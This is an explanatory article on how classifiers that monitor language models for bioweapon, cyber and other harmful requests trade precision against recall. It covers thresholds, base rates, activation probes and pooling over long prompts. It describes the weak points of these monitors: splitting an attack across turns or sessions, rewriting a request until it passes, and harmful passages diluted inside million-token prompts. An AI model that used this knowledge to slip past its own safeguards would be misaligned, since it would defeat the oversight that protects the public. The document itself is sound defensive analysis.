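# Precision and recall when weak signals are amplified in harmful-intent classifiers

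## How harmful-intent classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A harmful-intent classifier scores a request to an AI model, or a whole conversation, for how likely it is to seek help with serious harm. Developers mostly use these classifiers to detect requests for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. They run them alongside a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) because the model's training to refuse dangerous requests can fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives that weakness as the reason for adding a separate monitor to Gemini, Google's main language model.

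A classifier can miss a harmful request or flag an innocent one. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Raising one tends to lower the other, especially when the evidence of bad intent is faint and designers adjust the system to give it more weight.

### From a request to a flag

Suppose a user pastes code into a chat and asks the model to find security flaws in the code. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called an internal state, for each token at each layer. A classifier can work from the text or the internal states.

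The Gemini system uses the internal states. It takes one list of numbers per token, x₁ to xₙ, from a layer in the middle of the model, and a small trained function turns them into a single score. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the function is an average:

score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Engineers show the classifier many requests labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for innocent, and adjust w and b until the scores are as close to the labels as possible. Pooling is the rule that combines the scores for many tokens or turns into one score for the whole text. In this formula, it is a plain average.

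The operator then sets a threshold, and the system flags any request that scores at or above it. If the code review scores 0.55, the system flags it at a threshold of 0.4, but at 0.6 the model answers as usual. The scale depends on the mix of examples in training, which is very different from the mix in live traffic, so a score of 0.55 does not mean a 55% chance that this user is malicious.

Systems respond to a flag in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 uses fallback, meaning that a less capable model answers in its place. That model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking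 behavior* (2026).

### The main types of classifier

The simplest arrangement uses one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers worked this way. Its current biology safeguards also cover both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small AI systems that fire when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output.

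An output can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question. An exchange classifier addresses this by judging the reply, as the model writes it, together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with an older one that uses separate classifiers, by paying people to break both. The separate classifiers were broken by 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier by 2 in 226,000, though it used about 50% more computation. The rate per attempt roughly halved, but at the old rate the testers would have found only about four attacks in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from the time needed to find an attack that worked on every target question, which was 100 hours for the one found against the exchange classifier and an average of 27 hours for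 the four found against the older design. An exchange classifier is now part of the system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the language model it monitors. The model already computes those states to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and OpenAI runs them on GPT-6 Astra. A probe fits only one model, however, because the patterns in the internal states differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes new probes for each one.

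A language model can also act as the classifier, with a prompt that tells it what to look for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges content against a written policy, so changing the policy requires no new training data. Running it on everything is slow and expensive, and OpenAI says a classifier trained for the purpose may do better on complex risks. The system deployed on GPT-6 Astra is a cascade, in which a fast topic classifier selects which content a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard will judge.

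### Counting the errors

The same measures apply to every type of classifier. The invented table below shows how one might score 1,000 harmful and 1,000 innocent requests in a test. The last four columns give the results of setting the threshold at the bottom of each score band.

| Score band | Harmful requests | Innocent requests | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
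| 0.8 to 1.0 | 350 | 10 | 35% | 1% | 97% | 18% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 40 | 65% | 5% | 93% | 35% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 85% | 15% | 85% | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 250 | 95% | 40% | 70% | 68% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 50 | 600 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With the threshold at 0.6, the classifier flags 650 of the harmful requests and 50 of the innocent ones. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is 650 out of 1,000 harmful requests, or 65%. The remaining 35% are misses, and some papers report this share as the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is 50 out of 1,000 innocent requests, or 5%. Precision is 650 out of the 700 flagged requests, or 93%. The flag rate is 700 out of all 2,000 requests, or 35%.

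Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful. The tester set it at 50% for this test. Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single column of the table, so they stay the same if harmful requests become rarer. Precision uses both columns and falls as prevalence falls.

Each threshold gives one recall and one false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table's curve climbs steeply at first, to 35% recall at a 1% false-positive rate and 65% at 5%, and then flattens. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random innocent one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.91 for the one in the table.

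That single number can make a classifier look better than it is. Almost two thirds of the 0.91 comes from the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is above 40%, which is too high for any operator to run a product. Developers work at the far left edge of the curve, where the false-positive rate is very low. To compare their designs, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how many attacks got through.

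Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons queries with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On synthetic test prompts, it had a recall of 94.8%, no false positives and an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy close to 100%. Anthropic's classifier did produce false positives in live traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

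A false-positive rate depends on which innocent requests are used to measure it. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast version of Gemini, to detect cyber attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of hard negatives, which are innocent requests that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording. Quoting either figure alone would mislead readers about how often the classifier flags innocent requests.

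The flag rate is the easiest measure to collect because it requires no labeling. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real Claude traffic for a month and found a flag rate of 0.05%, so at most 0.05% of requests were wrongly flagged. Recall can't be calculated from this figure. More recently, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. This figure doesn't measure recall either, since the drop could come from fewer false alarms or more misses. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but checking this requires harmful test requests as well as a count of blocks.

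### What makes a signal weak

In the table, most harmful requests score well above most innocent ones. A weak signal is evidence of harmful intent that gives harmful and innocent requests heavily overlapping scores, as in the middle band, which contains 200 harmful requests and 100 innocent ones.

A classifier has to infer intent from words, which people also find hard. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) gathered human judgements on 1,275 difficult prompts from an existing safety dataset. They trained a classifier on a separate part of that dataset and picked prompts that it gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Annotators saw only the prompt, wrote down what they thought the user wanted, and marked the prompt safe or harmful. Where more than one person judged the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected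 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched the original ones only 72% of the time. The prompts were chosen to be hard, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic. But they limit how accurately anyone can measure a classifier's errors on such prompts, because some apparent misses and false alarms will be disagreements about the label.

The same question can come from a researcher or an attacker. Security firms break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find vulnerabilities before criminals do, so their requests look like a criminal's. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, but a classifier cannot verify either from the text. The same problem arises in biology, where making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic notes that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research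 on the toxic components of snake venom, and that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

If two people type exactly the same words, a classifier that sees only those words must give them the same score, so no threshold can separate them. To tell them apart, the classifier would need other information, such as the user's history or a verified identity.

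When a user splits harmful work into ordinary-looking pieces, the evidence exists but each piece contains little of it. OpenAI's threat model for cyber attacks assumes that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Splitting the work makes detection harder even within one conversation. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments missed about 9% of short attack requests and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, even though those synthetic conversations became openly malicious by the end.

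### Ways of amplifying a signal

Amplification is any change meant to make a weak signal trigger detection more often. The bluntest method is to lower the threshold. Anthropic did the equivalent for Fable 5 when it widened its "safety margin", a zone of probably innocent requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Designers can also change the pooling, for example by taking the highest token score instead of the average, so that a long text does not dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. They can change the representation the classifier uses as input. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built let fewer attacks through when it used every layer of the model than when it used only some. Designers can also change the training data, as Ferrao and colleagues did by training classifiers on human descriptions of what each user wanted. Or they can combine detectors, for instance by averaging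 the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. Lowering the threshold only moves a system along its existing ROC curve, which determines how many false positives accompany the extra recall. The other four methods may raise the curve itself, catching more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, but they may also fail to do so. Taking the highest token score, for example, makes the scores of innocent texts depend on their most suspicious tokens too.

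## Why catching more misuse usually means more false alarms

Because nearly all live traffic is innocent, lowering the threshold can add many more false alarms than correct detections. How many more depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the prevalence of misuse.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a system receives N requests. Let p be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. There are pN harmful requests, and the classifier flags a share R of them, which gives pRN correct flags. There are (1 − p)N innocent requests, and the classifier flags a share F of them, which gives (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives precision, and N cancels out:

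precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same formula from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives a version in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × R / F

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that a flagged request is harmful. They equal the prior odds, the odds before the classifier scores the request, multiplied by R / F. R / F is the likelihood ratio of a flag, or how many times as likely the classifier is to flag a harmful request as an innocent one.

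If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a precision of 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 999, meaning the classifier must flag harmful requests at 999 times the rate of harmless ones. Even a classifier that misses nothing therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or lower. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (Hughes-Oliver, 2018) gives the example of a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which looks excellent. At this prevalence its precision is 9.0%, and catching the last 1% of harmful requests would raise that only to 9.1%.

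The formula also means that precision measured on one kind of traffic does not carry over to another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested this in finance with a detector that treats sudden moves in US stock futures as signs of an economic announcement. They could check its results against official calendars of announcements. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, prevalence and precision were both 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, prevalence was 82% and precision was 91%. On a wider set of business days, prevalence was 10.5% and precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% precision for this third set, while the average precision from the first two sets would have suggested 95.5%.

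### A million requests

Suppose a classifier's scores for innocent requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful requests follow the same curve with a mean of 3, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. The system receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The operator first sets the threshold at 3.09, for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and then lowers it to 2.33, which raises the rate to 1%.

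| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 464 | 999 | 32% |
| 2.33 | 750 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Added by lowering it | 286 | 8,991 | 3% |

Recall rises from 46% to 75%, and precision falls from 32% to 7%. The operator catches 286 more harmful requests but has 9,277 more flags to deal with.

Marginal precision is the share of newly flagged requests that are harmful, which here is 3%. This figure matters when deciding whether to lower a threshold, because the earlier requests would have been flagged anyway. For a very small cut in the threshold, the slope of the ROC curve determines marginal precision. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) proves that this slope equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold score, which is how many times as common that exact score is among harmful requests as among innocent ones.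 Multiplying the prior odds by the slope gives the odds that the next flagged request is harmful.

In the example, the slope is 118 at the first threshold and 12 at the second. The share of additional flags that are correct starts at 11% and drops to about 1% by the time the threshold reaches 2.33. An operator who knows that 32% of current flags are correct could therefore overestimate how many of the next ones will be.

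The example assumes a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. The table below keeps the classifier and both thresholds the same and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision | Precision at 3.09 | Precision at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 82% | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 32% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 4% | 0.7% |

When a designer tests the change on equal numbers of harmful and innocent requests, recall rises sharply and precision falls by about one percentage point. In live traffic, the same change can make most of the flags false alarms.

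### Lowering the threshold on a fixed curve

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but its effect on precision depends on how the likelihood ratio changes with the score. In the example, the ratio at a score s is exp(3s − 4.5), which rises with s. Requests between the new and old thresholds therefore all have lower ratios than those above the old one, so the added flags are correct less often than the existing ones. The new precision is a weighted average of the two groups' precision, so it is lower than before.

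Hughes-Oliver proves more generally that precision can't rise as recall rises if the ROC curve only gets flatter from left to right and the highest score among harmful inputs is at least as high as the highest among innocent ones.

Anthropic made this kind of trade when it widened the safety margin for Fable 5. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The margin blocks a large fraction of the "low-risk dual use" category, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. It also blocks some benign work, such as debugging. Anthropic accepts these blocks to let fewer high-risk requests through.

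The proof fails when the likelihood ratio does not rise with the score. Suppose a classifier gives its highest scores to security newsletters that quote malicious code at length, while attackers word their requests more carefully and score slightly lower. The top band might contain 10 harmful requests and 90 innocent ones, and the next band 60 harmful and 40 innocent. Lowering the threshold to include both bands raises precision from 10% to 35%. Hughes-Oliver constructs a similar mathematical example in which precision starts at zero, rises, falls and then rises again as the threshold drops.

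An operator who finds such a pattern can do better than lower the threshold. Flagging only the second band would catch 60 of the 70 harmful requests with a precision of 60%. This reorders the requests, so the system moves to a different ROC curve. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) defines the best possible curve as the one produced by ranking cases by their likelihood ratio, and this curve never gets steeper from left to right. A lower threshold therefore can't raise precision on the best possible curve. If it does raise precision, the classifier is ranking some requests in the wrong order.

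### Rescaling the scores

If the operator multiplies every score and the threshold by 10, the system makes the same decisions as before. The signal only looks stronger, because the average harmful request in the example now scores 30 instead of 3.

Multiplying every request's score and the threshold by the same positive constant doesn't change which requests the system flags. If s is a request's score, t the threshold and c the constant, then s ≥ t exactly when cs ≥ ct, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it. Recall, the false-positive rate and precision are calculated from counts of flagged and unflagged requests, so they stay the same too.

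The argument works for any strictly increasing function, since such a function never changes which of two scores is higher. That includes most forms of recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves that strictly increasing recalibration leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at every corresponding threshold. Such recalibration can still be useful, because it can make a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of harm, but it can't separate harmful requests from innocent ones any better.

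If the operator multiplies the scores by 10 but forgets to move the threshold from 3.09, the effect is the same as lowering the original threshold to 0.309. Recall rises from 46% to 99.6% entirely because of this lower threshold, and the system flags about 378,000 innocent requests.

The proof applies only to the final score. If a system averages two detectors' scores, multiplying one detector's scores by 10 gives that detector more weight, which can change the order of the requests and therefore the curve.

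### Moving to a better curve

A better classifier can raise recall and precision together. In Sameni's formulas for two normal distributions, the AUROC rises when the means move further apart or the spread of the scores shrinks. New information about the request or the user can move the means apart, and removing noise from the scores can reduce their spread.

Suppose a redesign cuts the standard deviation in the example by a quarter, so that the means are four standard deviations apart instead of three. The operator can use this improvement in several ways.

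| Classifier and setting | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 46% | 32% |
| Improved, same recall | 0.002% | 46% | 96% |
| Improved, same false-positive rate | 0.1% | 82% | 45% |
| Improved, more false positives | 1% | 95% | 9% |

A better classifier improves both recall and precision if its false-positive rate stays at 0.1%. Raising the rate to 1% gives excellent recall but leaves precision far below where it started. Higher recall therefore usually comes with lower precision, but not always. The trade-off is common partly because lowering a threshold is much faster than the research needed to improve a classifier, and partly because designers often use an improvement to catch more harmful requests.

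Anthropic's published results seem to show a move to a better trade-off curve. Refusals fell from 0.073% of live traffic with the older system to 0.050% with the final one that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and serious attacks fell from about 19 to 5 per million attempts. The last figure rests on a single attack in 198,000 attempts, so chance could explain the drop in attacks. The last step in the redesign may also have been partly a trade of more refusals for fewer serious attacks, because the version just before the final one refused only 0.036% of traffic and had about 9 serious attacks per million attempts.

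Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to their usual refusal rate on WildChat and found that averaging the scores of a probe and a small language model let fewer recorded attacks through than using either one alone. Because the refusal rates were equal, the combination didn't catch more attacks just by refusing more ordinary chats.

An operator can also release a product with a broad classifier and improve its precision-recall curve later. Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier for Fable 5 so that people could use the model while the company kept working on the safeguards. It describes the tuning as a slow process of reducing both false positives and misses.

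### When two curves cross

One classifier dominates another if its ROC curve is at least as high everywhere. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) proves that such a classifier also has at least as much precision at every level of recall, and vice versa. An operator can then switch to it without first deciding how many false positives to accept. Sameni points out that it could still do worse on a particular group of users, because the curves are averages over everyone.

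However, curves often cross. Suppose a second classifier gives innocent requests the same scores as the original one in the example, but its scores for harmful requests have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Some harmful requests are now much easier to distinguish from innocent ones, while others are harder. The two classifiers' curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second classifier has higher recall (58% against 46%) and higher precision (37% against 32%). At a rate of 1%, it is slightly worse on both. Neither classifier is better at both rates, so the operator has to choose a false-positive rate first and compare the classifiers at that rate.

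An operator who needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% would choose the wrong classifier by comparing AUROCs, which are 0.98 for the original and 0.94 for the second. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that when curves cross, the area under the precision-recall curve can rank classifiers differently from the AUROC, and that it favors the one that does better at low false-positive rates. However, this area is still an average over many thresholds, most of which the operator will never use.

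### The same limit in predicting violence

Pretrial risk assessment in US courts provides an independent case. Courts use these tools on more than a million defendants a year to help decide whom to detain before trial. Between 2% and 5% of released defendants are typically arrested again for a violent felony before trial, so a label of "high risk" for violence needs a likelihood ratio between 19 and 49 to reach 50% precision. Pollanen estimates from published studies that current tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6.

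The most direct evidence comes from data on COMPAS, a widely studied tool, in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of the people who were later arrested for violence and 9.2% of those who were not, a ratio of 4.3. The dataset defines violence broadly, and 17.3% of people in it were arrested again for violence. Precision was 47%, but with the same ratio it would fall to 12% if the prevalence were 3%.

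One objection is that the data may understate the rate of violence, because judges detain the most dangerous people and nobody observes what they would have done if released. Pollanen replies that even if the prevalence were 6% instead of 3%, the ratio would still need to be about 16.

A stricter threshold can usually raise the likelihood ratio, though Pollanen calls the requirement a wall. A stricter threshold also lowers recall, and how well the scores separate the two groups limits how much recall a system can have at a given precision. One modern tool has an AUROC of about 0.65 for violence. If its scores were normally distributed, the two groups' mean scores would be only about half a standard deviation apart, and a threshold strict enough for 50% precision at a prevalence of 3% would catch about one violent defendant in a billion. By contrast, the classifier in the million-request example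 can reach 50% precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and still catch 35% of harmful requests.

The formula applies unchanged to text classifiers because it does not depend on what the scores measure. The low ratios may not apply, because a risk tool predicts what someone may do months later from facts such as past arrests, while a text classifier scores the request itself, which may openly ask for help with an attack.

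Some text classifiers achieve much higher ratios. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. It catches 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier finds, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. The ratio is therefore about 78, with recall close to the 75% in the million-request example. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 7%. The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so true recall could be lower if both systems miss the same conversations. An operator may accept 7% precision if a flag only leads to an inexpensive check, which is possible here because the system sends conversations for review and does not block them.

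The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the US government had no false positives in tests, so its measured ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate is infinite. But a test can't show that a false-positive rate is zero. To be 95% confident that the ratio is above 999, the testers would have to run about 3,200 innocent prompts that resemble live traffic without a false alarm.

A classifier that reads text can also have a low ratio of recall to false-positive rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates language models that check reference lists for faulty citations. If 2% of citations are faulty, GPT-5.1's precision is 4.0%, which implies a ratio of only about 2. Even a very high ratio can leave precision low when the target is rare. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses a classifier that searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language.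 Its recall is 99% and its false-positive rate is 0.01%, so its ratio is 9,900. It finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents but also flags 10 million others, so its precision is about 0.1%.

Another of Pollanen's arguments applies in part to harmful-intent classifiers. Heavily policed people collect more arrests and other risk markers even if they never commit violence. Pollanen models two groups with the same rate of violence and the same recall of 62.4%, but gives the nonviolent members of one group more markers. In that group, the false-positive rate is 14.8% rather than 1.1%, and precision is 11% rather than 64%. Security professionals and biologists are in a similar position because their ordinary requests resemble an attacker's. The mix of innocent cases also had a large effect on precision in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), where one detector's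 precision at 2% prevalence was 12% against ordinary cases and 4% against hard negatives.

Text classifiers are also vulnerable to attackers who rewrite a request until it gets through. This is mostly not a problem for risk tools, because a defendant can't rewrite a criminal record to get a lower score. Successful rewrites lower recall without changing the false-positive rate, so the likelihood ratio can fall below the value measured before release.

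When attackers and professionals send identical requests, a classifier can't improve its precision on those requests by analyzing the text more closely. If 50 professionals send a request for every attacker who does, flagging it has a precision of about 2%. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and exploit development on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

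## Pooling faint evidence across a long text or conversation

A prompt can run to a million tokens, for instance when a programmer pastes in several code repositories, and only a sentence or two may be harmful. A probe scores every token, so the system needs a pooling rule to turn a million scores into one. With the wrong rule, a probe that works well on short questions can miss nearly every attack in long prompts, or flag almost half of the harmless long prompts. Similar problems arise when the evidence is spread across several turns of a conversation, or across conversations from different accounts.

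### The main pooling rules

In the formulas below, z(t) is the score of token t before σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and n is the number of tokens. Several rules first smooth the scores with a sliding-window mean, which is the average of the M most recent scores:

m(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

This gives one value per position, so a second step must combine them. The last two columns of the table show each rule's result on two invented eight-token texts, with four-token windows and K = 2. One text has a single spike (0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the other has a sustained passage (0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0).

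| Rule | Formula | Spike | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | [z(1) + … + z(n)] / n | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | largest z(t) | 6 | 3 |
| Softmax weighting | w(1)z(1) + … + w(n)z(n), where w(t) = exp(z(t)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(n))] | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest m(t) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average of the K highest windows | mean of the K largest m(t) | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The maximum and softmax weighting score the spike higher, while the other rules score the passage higher. An innocent question that names a dangerous virus once may look like the spike, while instructions for using the virus would probably raise the scores of many tokens in a row.

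Two variants matter for the experiments below. An attention probe also uses softmax weights but computes them from a second learned score, so the probe can learn separately which tokens to weigh heavily and which look harmful. An exponential moving average, e(t) = αz(t) + (1 − α)e(t−1), replaces the window with an average in which older scores count for gradually less, and the system takes the highest e(t).

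### What happens as texts get longer

Suppose innocent tokens have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack contains 50 harmful tokens that score 3 on average. Those 50 tokens add 150 to the sum of the scores, so they raise the mean by 150/n. The mean of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the separation between harmful and innocent texts:

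separation = 150 / √n

The separation is about 4.7 standard deviations in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.47 in one of 100,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall for the same attack drops from 99% to 3%.

The maximum has the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as a text gets longer. Suppose each window in an innocent text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance that at least one of n independent windows does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 1,000 windows and 63% for 100,000.

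An operator can fix much of this by raising the threshold. If scores are normally distributed, moving the threshold from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations brings the false-positive rate on the longer texts back to 1%. This doesn't work for the mean, because the average scores of long harmful and innocent texts overlap almost completely. The next table compares three rules on the same 50-token attack. The thresholds in the first two columns give a 1% false-positive rate at each length, and the last column keeps the threshold from the short texts.

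| Rule | Recall, 1,000 tokens | Recall, 100,000 tokens, new threshold | 100,000 tokens, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 3% | 0% recall, 0% false positives |
| Highest token | 99.6% | about 50% | over 99% recall, 63% false positives |
| Highest mean of 16 tokens | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% recall, 63% false positives |

Windows do so well here because averaging 16 independent token scores cuts the noise to a quarter of its original level, which puts a fully harmful window 12 standard deviations above a harmless one. Averaging helps less on real text, where neighboring tokens tend to have related scores. If those scores had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would cut the noise only to about three quarters. Averaging also dilutes any harmful passage shorter than the window.

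### Results on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested most of these rules on cyber attacks. They trained their probes on 3,175 examples. Nearly all were short single prompts, and only 41 were attacks over several turns. For the long-text test, they joined coding questions to open-source repositories to make 812 innocent prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between the repositories. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks.

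Every threshold was set on short texts by minimizing a weighted average of the error rates. The test therefore shows how well a probe and its threshold together carry over to long texts.

| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Innocent long prompts flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest exponential average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
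| Attention, softmax weights | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Selected probe, highest attention-weighted window of 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Attention, softmax weights, trained on long texts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |

As in the calculation above, the mean misses almost everything and the maximum flags far too much. The selected probe comes close to the best on both kinds of error, missing three more attacks than the exponential average, though the numbers are small. There seem to be only 61 multi-turn hard negatives, which are conversations about security, so 75.41% is 46 conversations.

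Some of these differences come from thresholds that didn't transfer. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues repeated the test with stricter thresholds, obtained by giving misses less weight. The probe that took the maximum then flagged 3.82% of innocent long prompts instead of 43.97%, and still missed only 2.16% of long attacks. Most of its false alarms were therefore avoidable without changing the pooling rule. The comparison is imperfect because each result comes from the best of 100 training runs, and the new weighting may have changed which run was chosen.

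With a stricter threshold, the exponential average's false-positive rate on long prompts fell to 4.19%, but it still flagged 67.21% of the multi-turn hard negatives. The underlying scores apparently rise during any extended discussion of security, so a modest change of threshold can't correct the problem.

The mean probe is harder to judge. At its original threshold it flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of innocent long prompts, so a flag was only weak evidence of an attack. At the stricter threshold it missed every attack. A much looser threshold might have caught more, and only results at such thresholds could show how much of the failure is due to dilution rather than a threshold set too high for long texts. The calculation above suggests that both contribute.

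The attention probe's results suggest that the pooling formula alone does not explain its errors. The paper describes softmax weighting as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but in the results this probe flagged none of the innocent long prompts and missed most attacks. The same type of probe worked well after training on long texts. That training cost 22 times as much, so the main advantage of the selected window rule for a developer is that it achieves similar results with short training examples.

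### Training a probe to look for sustained evidence

Pooling also affects what a probe learns. Developers usually label a whole exchange as harmful or innocent, but a probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it must produce a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. If training gives every position equal weight, that paragraph appears once with the label 1 and once with the label 0. The probe's best fit is then to score the paragraph at 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful.

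Cunningham and colleagues changed two parts of the training to avoid this. They smoothed the scores with a sliding-window mean of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't make an exchange look harmful. They then weighted the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = w(1)L(1) + … + w(n)L(n), with w(t) proportional to exp(m(t)/τ)

L(t) is the ordinary classification error at position t, measured against the label of the whole exchange. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest-scoring windows. A window that scores 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −4. When an exchange starts harmlessly and later turns harmful, scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss. In an innocent exchange, the same weights penalize any window with a high score, which makes sense because one false flag is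 enough to block the rest of the reply.

In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it stores only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, at their usual 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. Windows of about 16 tokens let the fewest attacks through. The probe flagged more innocent scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The team cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence for prompts as long as Google's.

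*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that softmax weights still let a few alarming words dominate. The paper's probe uses the same 16-token windows but trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring ones. It therefore labels an exchange harmful with confidence only when several windows score high, and innocent only when even the eight highest scores are low.

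This requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. One extreme token raises 16 of them, so the eight highest can all contain that token. Each window includes only a sixteenth of the token's score, though, so the smoothing still provides some protection.

The second addition is a penalty on uneven scores:

penalty = Σ p(t)[m(t) − μ]² / Σ p(t), with p(t) = σ(m(t)/2)

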